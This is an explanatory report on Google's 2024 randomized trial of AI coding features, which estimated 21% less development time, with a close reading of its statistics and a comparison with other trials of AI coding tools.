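# Google's 2024 randomized trial of AI coding features and its estimate of 21% less development time

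## What did Google test, and how was the trial run?

In the summer of 2024, Google gave 96 of its software engineers the same programming task, half of them with three AI coding features and half without. It estimated that the features cut the time on task by about 21%. The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 40% cut to a 3% increase. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?* They first made the trial public in October 2024 and later presented it at the software engineering conference ICSE.

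Google wanted to know how much faster its engineers would finish a complex task, of the kind a large company assigns, if they had AI tools. The two best-known estimates at the time did not measure this. Peng and colleagues had reported in 2023 that developers finished a programming task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, but the task was small and done outside any company. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, pooled three experiments with 4,867 developers in their ordinary jobs. It found that those with access to an assistant completed about 26% more tasks, but it did not measure how long each task took.

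Google's usage statistics could not show whether its AI features saved engineers time. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that engineers accepted 37% of the code completions they saw, and that completion now supplied as many characters of code as engineers typed by hand. But engineers also have to read the suggestions, correct some of the ones they accept, and spend time on others that turn out to be useless. Google's one older result on speed came from *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022), which compared more than 10,000 engineers who had code completion with a control group and found 6% less time between builds and tests. Shortening these cycles may not make the whole task faster.

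### Trials, intervals and significance

Google randomly assigned engineers to an AI group, which did a task with the AI features, or a control group, which did the same task without them. If the engineers had chosen their own group, the AI group might have attracted more enthusiasts or people who write code all day, which could have caused a difference in speed. Random assignment balances the groups on average, but with 48 people in each, some imbalance is likely. In this trial, 44% of the AI group reported coding for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one in ten trials. The 21% estimate is adjusted for measured differences of this kind.

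More precisely, a 95% confidence interval contains the effect sizes whose P value is above 0.05, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains. The P value for an effect size is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the predicted result as the one observed, if that effect size were the true one and every other assumption behind the calculation held. If researchers ran many valid trials and computed a 95% interval for each, 95% of the intervals would on average contain the true effect. This does not mean that any single interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

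By convention, a result is *statistically significant* if the P value for "no effect" is 0.05 or less, which is equivalent to the 95% interval excluding zero. Google's interval includes zero, so its adjusted estimate is not statistically significant. A cut of about 21% still fits the data best, and zero is one of many values that fit less well but that the data cannot exclude, so the result is not evidence that the features did nothing. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings of such results in every group, including researchers and teachers of methodology.

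### How engineers write code at Google

Most of Google's software sits in a single shared repository, which holds the source code and the history of changes to it. Potvin and Levenberg (2016) report in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* that 95% of the company's developers used it and that it contained about two billion lines of code in January 2015. Engineers edit code in a personal workspace, and their changes enter the repository only after automated tests and a review by a colleague.

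Google engineers submit code for review as a change list (CL), one self-contained change that most other companies would call a pull request. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for its engineers, describes about 100 lines as a reasonable size and 1,000 lines as usually too large. It also calls for tests with any change in what the code does.

Engineers write code in an editor, a program that combines a text window with tools for searching, building and testing software. Nguyen, Revaj and colleagues (2025) report in *Smart Paste* that most Google developers use an in-house editor called Cider. The trial took place in Cider V, which includes the three AI features.

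### The three features

AI Code Completion predicts the code that comes after the cursor. As an engineer types, it shows the rest of the line, or several more lines, in grey, and the engineer presses Tab to accept the suggestion. For example, it may suggest a complete function call with the parameters filled in. In the version that Tabachnyk and Nikolov described in 2022, a language model wrote suggestions based on the code around the cursor, and a rule-based engine checked them for errors such as references to things that don't exist. In the programming language Go, about 8% of suggestions would not have compiled, and the checks removed 80% of those. By 2024 Google had moved to larger models.

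Smart Paste adapts copied code to its new surroundings. *Smart Paste for context-aware adjustments to pasted code* (Forte and Revaj, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who has a function for rounding down, Floor, and needs one for rounding up, Ceil. The engineer pastes a second copy of Floor, and Smart Paste proposes the new name and the changed operators. The proposal appears inside the pasted text, with deletions struck through, and the engineer presses Tab to accept it. Engineers at Google edit about a quarter of their pastes immediately, but accepted Smart Paste suggestions accounted for only 6.9% of all pastes. By June 2024 Google had turned the feature on by default in its most used editor.

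Natural Language to Code proposes code edits from a written request. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, describe what appears to be the same feature under a later name, Transform Code. The engineer selects some code, types an instruction such as "add tests" or "fix", and accepts or rejects the proposed edit. The average instruction is 37 characters long, and Google intends the feature for small changes, not complete implementations. Code completion and Smart Paste run automatically, but engineers have to remember to trigger Natural Language to Code, which may matter for the trial. Chandra and Tabachnyk wrote that experiments which relied on users remembering to trigger a feature had failed to scale, and Paradis and colleagues thought this feature had a steeper learning curve than the other two. Because the AI group had all three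 features at once, the trial estimates their combined effect but not how much each contributed.

Each of the three features suggests an edit, and the engineer decides whether to accept it. The engineer still plans the work, runs the tests and works out why a test fails. None of the features is a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps. In June 2024 Chandra and Tabachnyk saw only "initial evidence of feasibility" for systems that go from diagnosing a problem to delivering the fix. By January 2026 Tabachnyk and colleagues were treating agents as a separate stage of development, beyond the features they had measured. The 21% is an estimate for the suggestion tools of mid-2024, and applying it to the agents of late 2026 would be a guess.

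### Procedure and task

A separate team at Google recruited the engineers in June and July 2024. Candidates needed at least a year at the company, knowledge of the programming language C++, familiarity with Cider V, and some experience with Google's infrastructure for logging data, which was the task's domain. About 62% of the engineers counted C++ among their three most used languages, and their average expertise in data logging was 1.3 on a scale from 0 (learner) to 3 (expert). Their seniority ranged from early career to just below the first executive level.

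The participants first filled in a questionnaire about how many hours a day they coded, which languages they used, and how often they used AI tools in each of 13 areas of work, from debugging to writing documents. On average, they reported using AI more than once a week in about three of those areas. Everyone then received training in the tools, including the engineers who would later work without AI, so differences in training cannot explain a difference in speed. Google then randomly assigned 48 engineers to each group, and they did the task and filled in a closing questionnaire.

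Each engineer received a change list of ten files and 474 lines and had to turn it into a working service that logs messages. That is a large change by the standards of Google's guide, though a reviewer might still accept one of that size. The task was complete when all the tests passed. Paradis and colleagues designed the task to take no more than three hours and tried it out on eight engineers beforehand.

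The outcome was the number of minutes each engineer spent on coding activity for the task in the editor. This excluded the questionnaires and code review, since the task ended when the tests passed. Of the 96 engineers, 93 completed the task, 47 in the AI group and 46 in the control group, so dropout was similar in both groups. Times ranged from 4 to 271 minutes, with an average of 104 and a standard deviation of about an hour. With that much variation between individuals, groups of 48 can give only a rough estimate of a tool's effect.

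### What the design can and cannot support

Much of the design is good. The participants were professional software developers using their everyday editor, and the task resembled their normal work far more closely than a programming exercise does. A test suite determined when the task was complete, which left little to the timekeeper's judgment.

Engineers in the control group normally had these AI features in their editor, and Google told them to switch the features off for the task. The trial thus compared engineers who had their usual tools with engineers who had just lost some of them, rather than with people who had never had them. Someone who relies on code completion may be slower without it for an afternoon than someone who never used it, which would inflate the estimate. A control participant who left a feature running would lower it. Google also could not hide from participants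 which group they were in.

All 96 engineers did the same task, so the result depends on that task's mix of work. Smart Paste, for example, helps only as much as the task calls for pasting. The code was also new to the participants, whereas much everyday programming is in code the engineer has known for months. Familiarity could increase or reduce the effect, because an engineer who knows the code needs suggestions less but can judge them faster. Paradis and colleagues point out that real work often has no obvious or definitive solution, while a task with a fixed set of tests must have one.

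It is also unclear how well the result applies outside Google. The company trains its features on its own repository and on records of its engineers' edits, so the suggestions fit its libraries and its engineers' habits in a way that a general product's may not. Another firm could see a smaller effect with the same kind of tool, or a larger one if its engineers are less skilled.

Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they were evaluating their own team's product. One of them, Satish Chandra, belonged to the team responsible for Google's development environments and also co-wrote the June 2024 account of the company's AI tools. The researchers say that nobody outside Google can use the tools, and that intellectual property concerns made it difficult to hand the study to an outside firm. Random assignment and separate recruitment limit the room for bias, but Google still chose the task, provided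 the training and analyzed the results.

Finally, Paradis and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code beyond whether it passed the tests. In ordinary work, a reviewer at Google also looks at design, complexity, naming and style, and may send the change back several times before approving it. If AI suggestions led engineers to write code that passed sooner but needed more correction afterwards, the measured time would not have included that extra work.

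## What does the 21% figure mean, and how certain is it?

Engineers in the AI group took an average of 96 minutes to complete the task, and those in the control group took 114. That is a reduction of 16%, smaller than the 21% Google reports. The figures differ because Paradis and colleagues analyzed the logarithm of time on task instead of the minutes themselves, and then adjusted for differences between the engineers. Depending on which of these steps one takes, the estimated reduction ranges from 16% to 26%.

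| Comparison | Difference in log time (standard error) | Change in time on task | P value for "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes, unadjusted | – | 16% less | about 0.15 |
| Log time, unadjusted | about -0.29 | 25% less | 0.038 |
| Log time, adjusted for task factors | -0.30 (0.14) | 26% less | below 0.05 |
| Log time, adjusted for developer factors | -0.24 (0.14) | 21% less | 0.086 |
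| Log time, adjusted for both | -0.25 (0.14) | 22% less | between 0.05 and 0.10 |

Two of these entries, the P value of 0.15 and the difference of -0.29, do not appear in the paper. The P value follows from the standard errors of the two averages, and the difference follows from a published correlation. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if Google repeated the trial with new engineers. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

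The developer factors are seniority, hours of development work per day, and the number of areas of work in which an engineer often used AI. The task factors are expertise in data logging and whether C++ was among the engineer's three most used languages. Paradis and colleagues ran all three adjusted analyses and preferred the one with developer factors because it fitted the data best, but it explains only about 10% of the variation in log time.

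The paper's abstract states that AI "significantly shortened" time on task and gives 21% as the best estimate, but no single analysis supports both statements. The 21% estimate is not statistically significant, and the significant results are reductions of 25% and 26%.

### Why the analysis uses log time

Task times cannot fall below zero but can run very long, so a few slow engineers strongly influence an average in minutes. A tool's effect is also likely to be roughly proportional. If it saves a fast engineer 20 minutes out of 100, it may save a slow one 40 out of 200. Both are cuts of 20%, so they are the same size on a logarithmic scale, 0.22.

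Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back to minutes gives the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to very long times. It is about 75 minutes for the AI group and 100 for the control group, a 25% reduction.

If AI had shortened everyone's time by the same proportion, the geometric and ordinary means would have fallen by the same percentage. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of model for a trial by the evaluation organization METR. They point out that the model gives a ratio of ordinary means only if the variation it leaves unexplained is independent of whether people had AI. This condition probably failed at Google. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 64 minutes in the AI group and 55 in the control group, although the AI group's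 mean was lower. The AI group's times were therefore more spread out relative to their mean, which pulls their geometric mean further below their ordinary one.

The log analysis estimates a typical proportional change in development time, but a manager who wants to know how many hours the features would save in total needs the difference in average minutes. That difference is 18 minutes saved per engineer, with a 95% interval from a little over 40 minutes saved to about 6 minutes lost.

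### From the coefficient to a percentage

The preferred model gives the AI features a coefficient b of -0.24, which is the difference in log time between an engineer with the features and an otherwise similar engineer without them. The formula for the percentage cut is (1 - exp(b)) × 100, where exp(b) is the ratio of the two times:

- For the estimate, exp(-0.24) = 0.79, which is 21% less time.
- For the lower end of the interval, exp(-0.51) = 0.60, which is 40% less time.
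- For the upper end, exp(0.03) = 1.03, which is 3% more time.

A task that takes 100 minutes without the features would take 79 minutes with them, and anything from 60 to 103 minutes is reasonably compatible with the data. Each end of the interval can be converted from log units separately because a larger coefficient always gives a larger ratio. Paradis and colleagues print the interval only in log units, beside the 21%, so a reader could mistake -0.51 for a 51% cut rather than a 40% one.

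An engineer who needs 21% less time can do 1/0.79 = 1.27 times as much of the same work in an hour, so "21% faster" is a loose description of this result. Strictly, working 21% faster would cut time by only 17%. Becker and colleagues, who also use "speedup" for a change in time, call their usage "a mild abuse of language". The difference is small here, but it grows with the size of the effect. At the favorable end of Google's interval, 40% less time means 67% more work per hour.

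### Why adjustment makes the effect smaller

The AI group had an advantage unrelated to AI because it included more of the engineers who did five or more hours of development work a day. With the other factors in the model held constant, these engineers needed 32% less time than their colleagues (a coefficient of -0.38).

Engineers with these long hours made up 44% of the AI group and 28% of the control group. Multiplying that difference of 0.16 by 0.38 gives an effect of about 0.06 in log time. The control group was very slightly more senior, which offsets about 0.01 of this. Removing the remaining 0.05 from the unadjusted difference of -0.29 gives -0.24, the coefficient in the preferred model. The imbalance in working hours therefore explains nearly all of the drop in the estimate from 25% to 21%.

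The adjustment is sound in principle because the engineers reported their hours before Google assigned them to groups, so the assignment cannot have influenced their answers. But the measure is crude. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools*, a companion paper by Paradis, Murillo and colleagues (2025), reports that the question was about "development tasks" in general and offered five ranges, from under one hour to 13 or more. The analysis merged these into two ranges, so someone who spends five hours a day on development counts the same as someone who spends twelve.

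Adjustment can also make an estimate more precise if the factors predict the outcome well. Becker and colleagues asked developers to forecast how long each task would take without AI, and including these forecasts in the model substantially increased the power of their trial. The factors in Google's trial were much weaker predictors, and the standard error is 0.14 in all three adjusted models. The result lost its statistical significance because the estimate moved a little closer to zero while the uncertainty stayed about the same. The P value was 0.038 before adjustment and 0.086 after it, which is only a small difference in the strength of the evidence.

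### Was the trial large enough?

The *power* of a trial is its probability of producing a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Paradis and colleagues write that their trial was "adequately powered to test our main effect". The standard error allows a rough check of this claim, but that calculation is not in their paper.

A trial of this size has roughly a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Google estimates. To be statistically significant, an estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 1.96 × 0.14 = 0.27 in log time, or a 24% cut in development time. If the true effect were a 21% cut, or -0.24 in log time, estimates from repeated trials would scatter around -0.24 with a standard error of 0.14, and only about 40% of them would reach -0.27.

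Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. This requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the standard error would have to fall from 0.14 to about 0.086. Since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of engineers, the trial would have needed about 250 engineers instead of 96.

The authors' statement may still be correct for the effect they had in mind. With 96 engineers, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a cut in development time of about 32%. It would almost certainly have detected a cut of 56%, the earlier estimate for GitHub Copilot that they cite in their hypothesis. But they also cite an estimate of 26%, and the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of about that size. In the companion paper, Paradis and colleagues say that power calculations on earlier experiments, including this one, suggest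 that "more than 100 participants are necessary" for statistical significance. By the calculation above, about 125 engineers would have given an even chance of a statistically significant result.

Low power also means that if the true cut is 21%, a trial this size can reach significance only by overestimating it, since estimates below 24% fall short of the threshold. Readers who trust only significant results would then accept only overestimates. The power calculation adds no evidence about whether the features work, because the interval already contains that information. It is mainly useful for planning a repeat of the trial.

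### Did some engineers benefit more than others?

Paradis and colleagues predicted that the features would help engineers more if those engineers coded for more hours a day, were more senior, or used AI tools more often. They tested each prediction with an interaction term, a coefficient for how much the effect of AI differs between kinds of engineer. None of the three terms was statistically significant.

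The estimated effect of AI differed most by hours of development work. Among engineers who reported less than five hours a day, the estimated typical time is about 106 minutes without AI and 92 with it, a cut of 13%. Among those who reported five hours or more, the estimates are 90 and 59 minutes, a cut of 35%. The interaction term for this difference is -0.29, with a standard error of 0.29, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if AI helped both groups equally. Only about 35 of the 96 engineers were in the group with longer hours.

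Paradis and colleagues nevertheless call this prediction "partially supported", partly because the model as a whole was significant (p = 0.018). That result means that AI, working hours and the interaction between them, taken together, predict time on task. This could easily be true even if AI helped everyone by the same proportion, so the result does not bear on the prediction.

The P value is 0.706 for seniority and 0.235 for frequency of AI use, and Paradis and colleagues reject both predictions. Yet in their discussion they write that more senior developers "may work *even faster*" with the tools, and they suggest that AI cannot yet close a skill gap on complex tasks. The trial does show that senior engineers were faster in general, with each step up in level associated with 15% less time after adjustment. But a P value of 0.706 is almost no evidence that they gained more from AI.

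The remarks about senior engineers and heavy coders are best read as hypotheses to test in a much larger trial. If the true interaction with working hours were -0.29, a trial of the same design would need about 750 engineers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Errors and oddities in the paper

Several numbers in the paper do not fit together. Most of these problems are harmless:

- In the text, the average log time is 4.6 for the AI group and 4.3 for the control group, which would make the AI group slower. Every other result points the other way, so Paradis and colleagues appear to have swapped the two numbers.
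- They give 60.3 minutes as the standard error of the average time for all participants. With 96 people, a standard error of that size would imply a standard deviation of almost ten hours, when the longest time was four and a half. The number must be the standard deviation itself, and the standard error is about 6 minutes.
- They describe their significance test as Student's t-test, but its 83.6 degrees of freedom belong to Welch's version, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. Welch's is the better choice for these data, so only the label is wrong.

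The number of participants in the analysis is unclear. The averages of 96 and 114 minutes come from the 93 engineers who finished, but the regression table gives a sample of 96. Engineers who did not finish have no completion time, so the regressions apparently use the time they spent before stopping, which would make them look faster than they were. Two of the three who did not finish were in the control group, so this would tend to understate the effect of AI, if it matters at all. The paper has data on C++ use for only 95 engineers, so the two models that include it cannot have used all 96 unless someone filled in the missing answer.

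The shortest recorded time, 4.4 minutes, could matter more. Google expected the task to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours. Timing ran from when an engineer created a workspace for the task until the last activity in the editor. Someone who gave up almost immediately would have a time this short, and someone who did most of the work in a different workspace might too. Paradis and colleagues do not say which group this engineer was in or whether the engineer finished.

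Taking logarithms reduces the influence of very long times but increases that of very short ones. The logarithm of 4.4 is 1.48, about 3 below the average of 4.46, so one such value lowers the average of a group of 48 by 3/48, or about 0.06. It also accounts for about a fifth of the variation in log time among the 96 engineers. If this engineer was in the AI group, leaving the record out would change the estimated cut from 21% to roughly 16%. If the engineer was in the control group, the estimated cut would rise to roughly 26% and probably become statistically significant. These approximations ignore the engineer's other characteristics. Google could settle the question by publishing the analysis with and without this record.

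### How others repeat the figure

The 21% figure usually appears without its confidence interval. Becker and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, and the companion paper from Google both cite a 21% speedup without indicating any uncertainty. Pearson writes in *Gen AI Research*, a blog post for the software company LinearB, that developers using AI "completed software development tasks 21% faster", although the trial tested only one task.

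Some papers do mention the loss of significance. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) notes it in a table of 35 studies, but gives no interval and lists the three AI features as "three complex tasks". *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 21% that was not significant after adjustment, although the 21% is itself the adjusted estimate. It adds that, in contrast to previous work, senior participants "were faster with AI than juniors". Senior engineers were faster overall, but a reader could easily take the quotation to mean that they gained more from AI.

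*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a May 2026 review of 67 sources, makes a more serious error by merging the trial with separate research. It also attributes the trial to "Paradkar et al.", though none of the trial's authors has that name. One of its tables gives the sample as about 4,867 and lists a 26% increase in throughput alongside the 21% speedup. The larger sample and the 26% come from the three pooled experiments by Cui, Demirer and colleagues. Google's sample was about a fiftieth of that size. With 4,867 engineers and the same variation between them, the interval around a 21% cut would run from about 18% to 24%, leaving little doubt that the features saved time on this task.

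## Why do other randomized trials give different answers?

Randomized trials of AI coding tools have produced estimates from 56% less time on task to 19% more. Google's interval, from 40% less to 3% more, excludes both of these estimates. Most of the trials are small, so chance probably explains some of the spread. But chance does not explain the 19% increase well. METR found that increase in 2025 among experienced developers working on code they had known for years.

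METR has since repeated its trial with newer tools. It published the results in February and warned that they are unreliable (METR 2026). In another 2026 trial, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 52 developers a task that required an unfamiliar programming library (Shen and Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*).

| Trial | Participants | Tools and date | Task | Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
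|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | Small web server | Time on task | 56% less | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui, Demirer and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | Ordinary work | Throughput | 26% more | about 6% to 46% more |
| Google | 96 of its engineers | Three editor features, mid-2024 | Logging service | Time on task | 21% less | 40% less to 3% more |
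| Becker and colleagues (METR) | 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor Pro, early 2025 | 246 of their own tasks | Time on task | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| METR follow-up, returning | 10 of the same developers | Newer tools, from August 2025 | Their own tasks | Time on task | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR follow-up, new | 47 open-source developers | Newer tools, from August 2025 | Their own tasks | Time on task | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |
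| Shen and Tamkin (Anthropic) | 52 mostly junior developers | Chat assistant using GPT-4o | Unfamiliar Python library | Time on task | about 2 minutes less | includes zero |

### Larger gains in the early trials

Peng and colleagues ran their trial in 2022, when Copilot only suggested code as a developer typed. They hired freelancers online and asked them to write a web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161.

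The two trials do not necessarily disagree, even though a 56% cut lies outside Google's interval, because the 56% estimate is uncertain too. The estimates differ by 35 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 20 points. If both tools had the same true effect, chance would produce a difference of 35 points or more about 9% of the time.

The difference in tasks also gives good reason to expect a larger effect in the earlier trial. Becker and colleagues point out that its task, a basic web server, is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code that language models learn from. The freelancers also had no existing system to understand, while Google's engineers had to understand ten files before they could finish the service.

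Cui, Demirer and colleagues instead studied ordinary work, in field experiments that randomized access to Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and a third, unnamed company. The *Management Science* version reports a 26.08% increase in completed tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. Each experiment's results were noisy on their own, and the combined estimate applies to developers who adopted Copilot because they were offered it.

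A 26% rise in throughput is different from a 26% cut in time, although Google's interval includes a 26% cut. If developers spent the same hours on changes of the same size, completing 26% more changes would mean spending 21% less time on each, which matches Google's estimate. The match is only weak confirmation, because both intervals are wide and those two conditions rarely hold. Developers do much besides writing code, so finishing a task a given percentage faster saves a smaller percentage of their week. They may also split their work into smaller changes when they have AI, which would raise the count without saving time.

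### The slowdown in METR's 2025 trial

In METR's trial, Becker and colleagues measured time, as Google did, but the developers chose their own work. The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits, or recorded changes, to it.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, an editor that includes a coding agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported their own times, including time spent on corrections after review.

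In METR's trial, every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in speed between developers could not distort the comparison. This is largely why METR's standard error is only about 0.08 in log time, compared with 0.14 for Google's trial, even though METR had a sixth as many participants. The disadvantage is that the result comes from only 16 people and may not apply to other developers.

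Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers mistook a slowdown for a speedup, and their estimate after the trial was off by almost 40 percentage points. This is a strong reason to discount surveys that ask developers how much time AI saves them.

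METR's estimate and Google's differ by 0.41 in log time, with a standard error of about 0.16. If the true effects were the same, a gap that large would arise about 1% of the time, so the trials probably measured different effects.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and the evidence on the other ten was mixed, unclear or absent. They count familiarity with the code among the five because AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best. Two others are the projects' size and complexity, and the AI's unreliable output. This evidence comes from comparisons within the trial, which did not randomize familiarity, so it is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown.

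### Why METR distrusts its follow-up

METR began the follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. The estimates for both groups show a time saving, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true saving is larger than either estimate, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial. A growing share said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from the tools. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

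Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others submitted such tasks but were less likely to finish them if they had to work without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way.

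Coding agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something unrelated while they waited for one to finish, which made it unclear how many minutes to count toward each task.

METR's argument about the direction of the bias is plausible, but it depends partly on developers' expectations, which METR's first trial showed can be very wrong. The withheld tasks would have raised the estimated saving only if AI actually helped more with them than with the other tasks. METR also writes that the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest a "material acceleration" from recent models, while the February post calls the same data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. The February post's description fits the intervals better.

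### Would a fixed task avoid these problems?

Google ran a fixed-task trial, in which every participant does the same task. METR lists this design among its options for future research. Developers cannot withhold tasks, because the researchers choose the task. Time is also easier to measure, because participants have no other work to switch to during the session.

Assigning a fixed task does not stop people from refusing to join, or from quitting when they land in the control group. Neither seems to have been a serious problem for Google in 2024, when 46 of 48 control engineers finished. Those engineers had to give up their AI features for only one task of up to three hours, whereas METR asked developers to do half of a long list of tasks without AI. A short trial with good pay might still work, but taking away the control group's usual tools, already a weakness of Google's trial, would be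 a bigger problem with developers who have relied on agents for a year. A fixed task also cannot measure changes in what developers choose to work on, which some of METR's participants reported.

In a recent trial by Anthropic, developers learned a Python library called Trio by building two small features with it, and half of them had a chat assistant that could write the code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it could have saved. The larger effect was on how well developers understood the library, which measuring speed alone would not have shown. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, a statistically significant difference.

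In November 2026 METR tried another way around the reluctance to work without AI, by giving every participant an AI model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

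That is a 45% cut in time, but it is not comparable with Google's 21%, because it measures the gain from replacing one AI model with a better one. It is also an early result from a single task. The outcome measure suits work with agents, though, because METR counted only hours of active human work and left out time when an agent ran unattended.

### Which differences between the trials matter?

Familiarity with the code could explain only part of the disagreement between trials. Google's engineers and Peng's freelancers were new to their code and apparently saved time, while METR's developers knew theirs well and lost time. But Anthropic's participants had never used the library they worked with, and they gained little speed. The ten developers who returned for METR's follow-up were no less experienced than before, yet the estimated effect for them changed from a slowdown to a saving. Experienced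 developers may have had little to gain from early-2025 tools but more to gain from later ones.

Task length explains very little of the difference in results. Without AI, the web server took freelancers 161 minutes and the logging service took Google's engineers 114 minutes, while METR's tasks averaged about two hours. The amount of surrounding code varied much more. The web server was a standalone program, Google's task was confined to ten files, and METR's developers had to fit their changes into very large projects with strict standards.

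Differences in developers' experience are a common explanation, because Cui, Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers. Google's trial did not find a clear difference by seniority, but it was too small to rule one out. If experience were the explanation, Anthropic's mostly junior participants should have gained a lot, but they did not. METR's developers were both very experienced and very familiar with their code, so its trial cannot separate the effects of experience and familiarity.

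Cui, Demirer and colleagues measured a different outcome from the other trials, but the choice of outcome probably does not explain why METR and Google disagree. METR included time spent on corrections after review, while Google stopped timing when the tests passed. To turn Google's result into a 19% slowdown, the AI group would have needed about 40 minutes more correction per engineer than the control group, on a task that took the AI group 96 minutes. Neither outcome measures how useful the work was, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a May 2026 survey of AI users.

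Better tools cannot explain the order of the results before late 2025. The oldest tool had the largest estimated benefit, and METR's participants, who had the newest tools, slowed down. Comparing METR's two trials is more informative because some of the same developers took part in both. The estimated effect of AI went from 19% more time to 18% less, a change of 0.37 in log time, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the two estimates are treated as independent. Chance alone would produce a change that large about 2% of the time. Improved tools are a likely cause, but the developers also had more practice with AI by then, and the ten who returned may differ from the six who did not.

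### What a meta-analysis adds

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 productivity estimates from 14 studies, ten of them randomized. The studies measured different things, including completion time and number of commits, so the meta-analysis converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. In Google's trial the standard deviation was about 60 minutes, so a g of 0.33 would be a saving of 20 minutes.

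The overall estimate is 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. It is 0.73 for laboratory studies, 0.19 for studies in companies and 0.01 for open-source projects, and the last two are not statistically significant. This is evidence that the setting matters, and differences in setting account for about 36% of the variation between studies. But only three studies took place in companies, and the P value of 0.448 for that group implies an interval from about -0.3 to 0.7. The effect of setting also has several possible explanations, since laboratory tasks tend to be shorter, more structured and less dependent on existing code.

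Measuring effects in g may exaggerate the contrast, because the same percentage gain gives a smaller g when the outcome varies more between people or projects. Commit counts vary much more than people's results on one assigned task. A modest g in a field study can therefore reflect a sizable percentage gain.

Google's trial could be categorized as either a company study or a laboratory study. The participants were a company's engineers using its own editor, but they all did one assigned task under controlled conditions. Only one of the 14 studies used C++, the language Google required, which suggests that the trial is among them but doesn't show which category it is in. The published averages give the trial a g of about 0.30, with an interval from about -0.1 to 0.7. That is close to the overall average, compatible with the estimate for companies, and just short of the one for laboratories.

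Results vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular workplace. If true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Maier and colleagues estimate, 95% of them would lie between roughly -0.6 and 1.3. Studies with a lower risk of bias had a smaller average effect, 0.08 against 0.50, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

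Maier and colleagues also found that their estimate stayed stable as they added studies in order of publication, and they suggest that more capable models may not drive productivity gains. The evidence for this is thin because a running average responds slowly to new results. The studies also all appeared by 2025, so they contain little evidence about coding agents.

### How far the tools have moved on

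METR also tests what AI models can do without human help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts take on tasks at which the model has a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on software tasks. Google's engineers took an average of 104 minutes on the trial's task.

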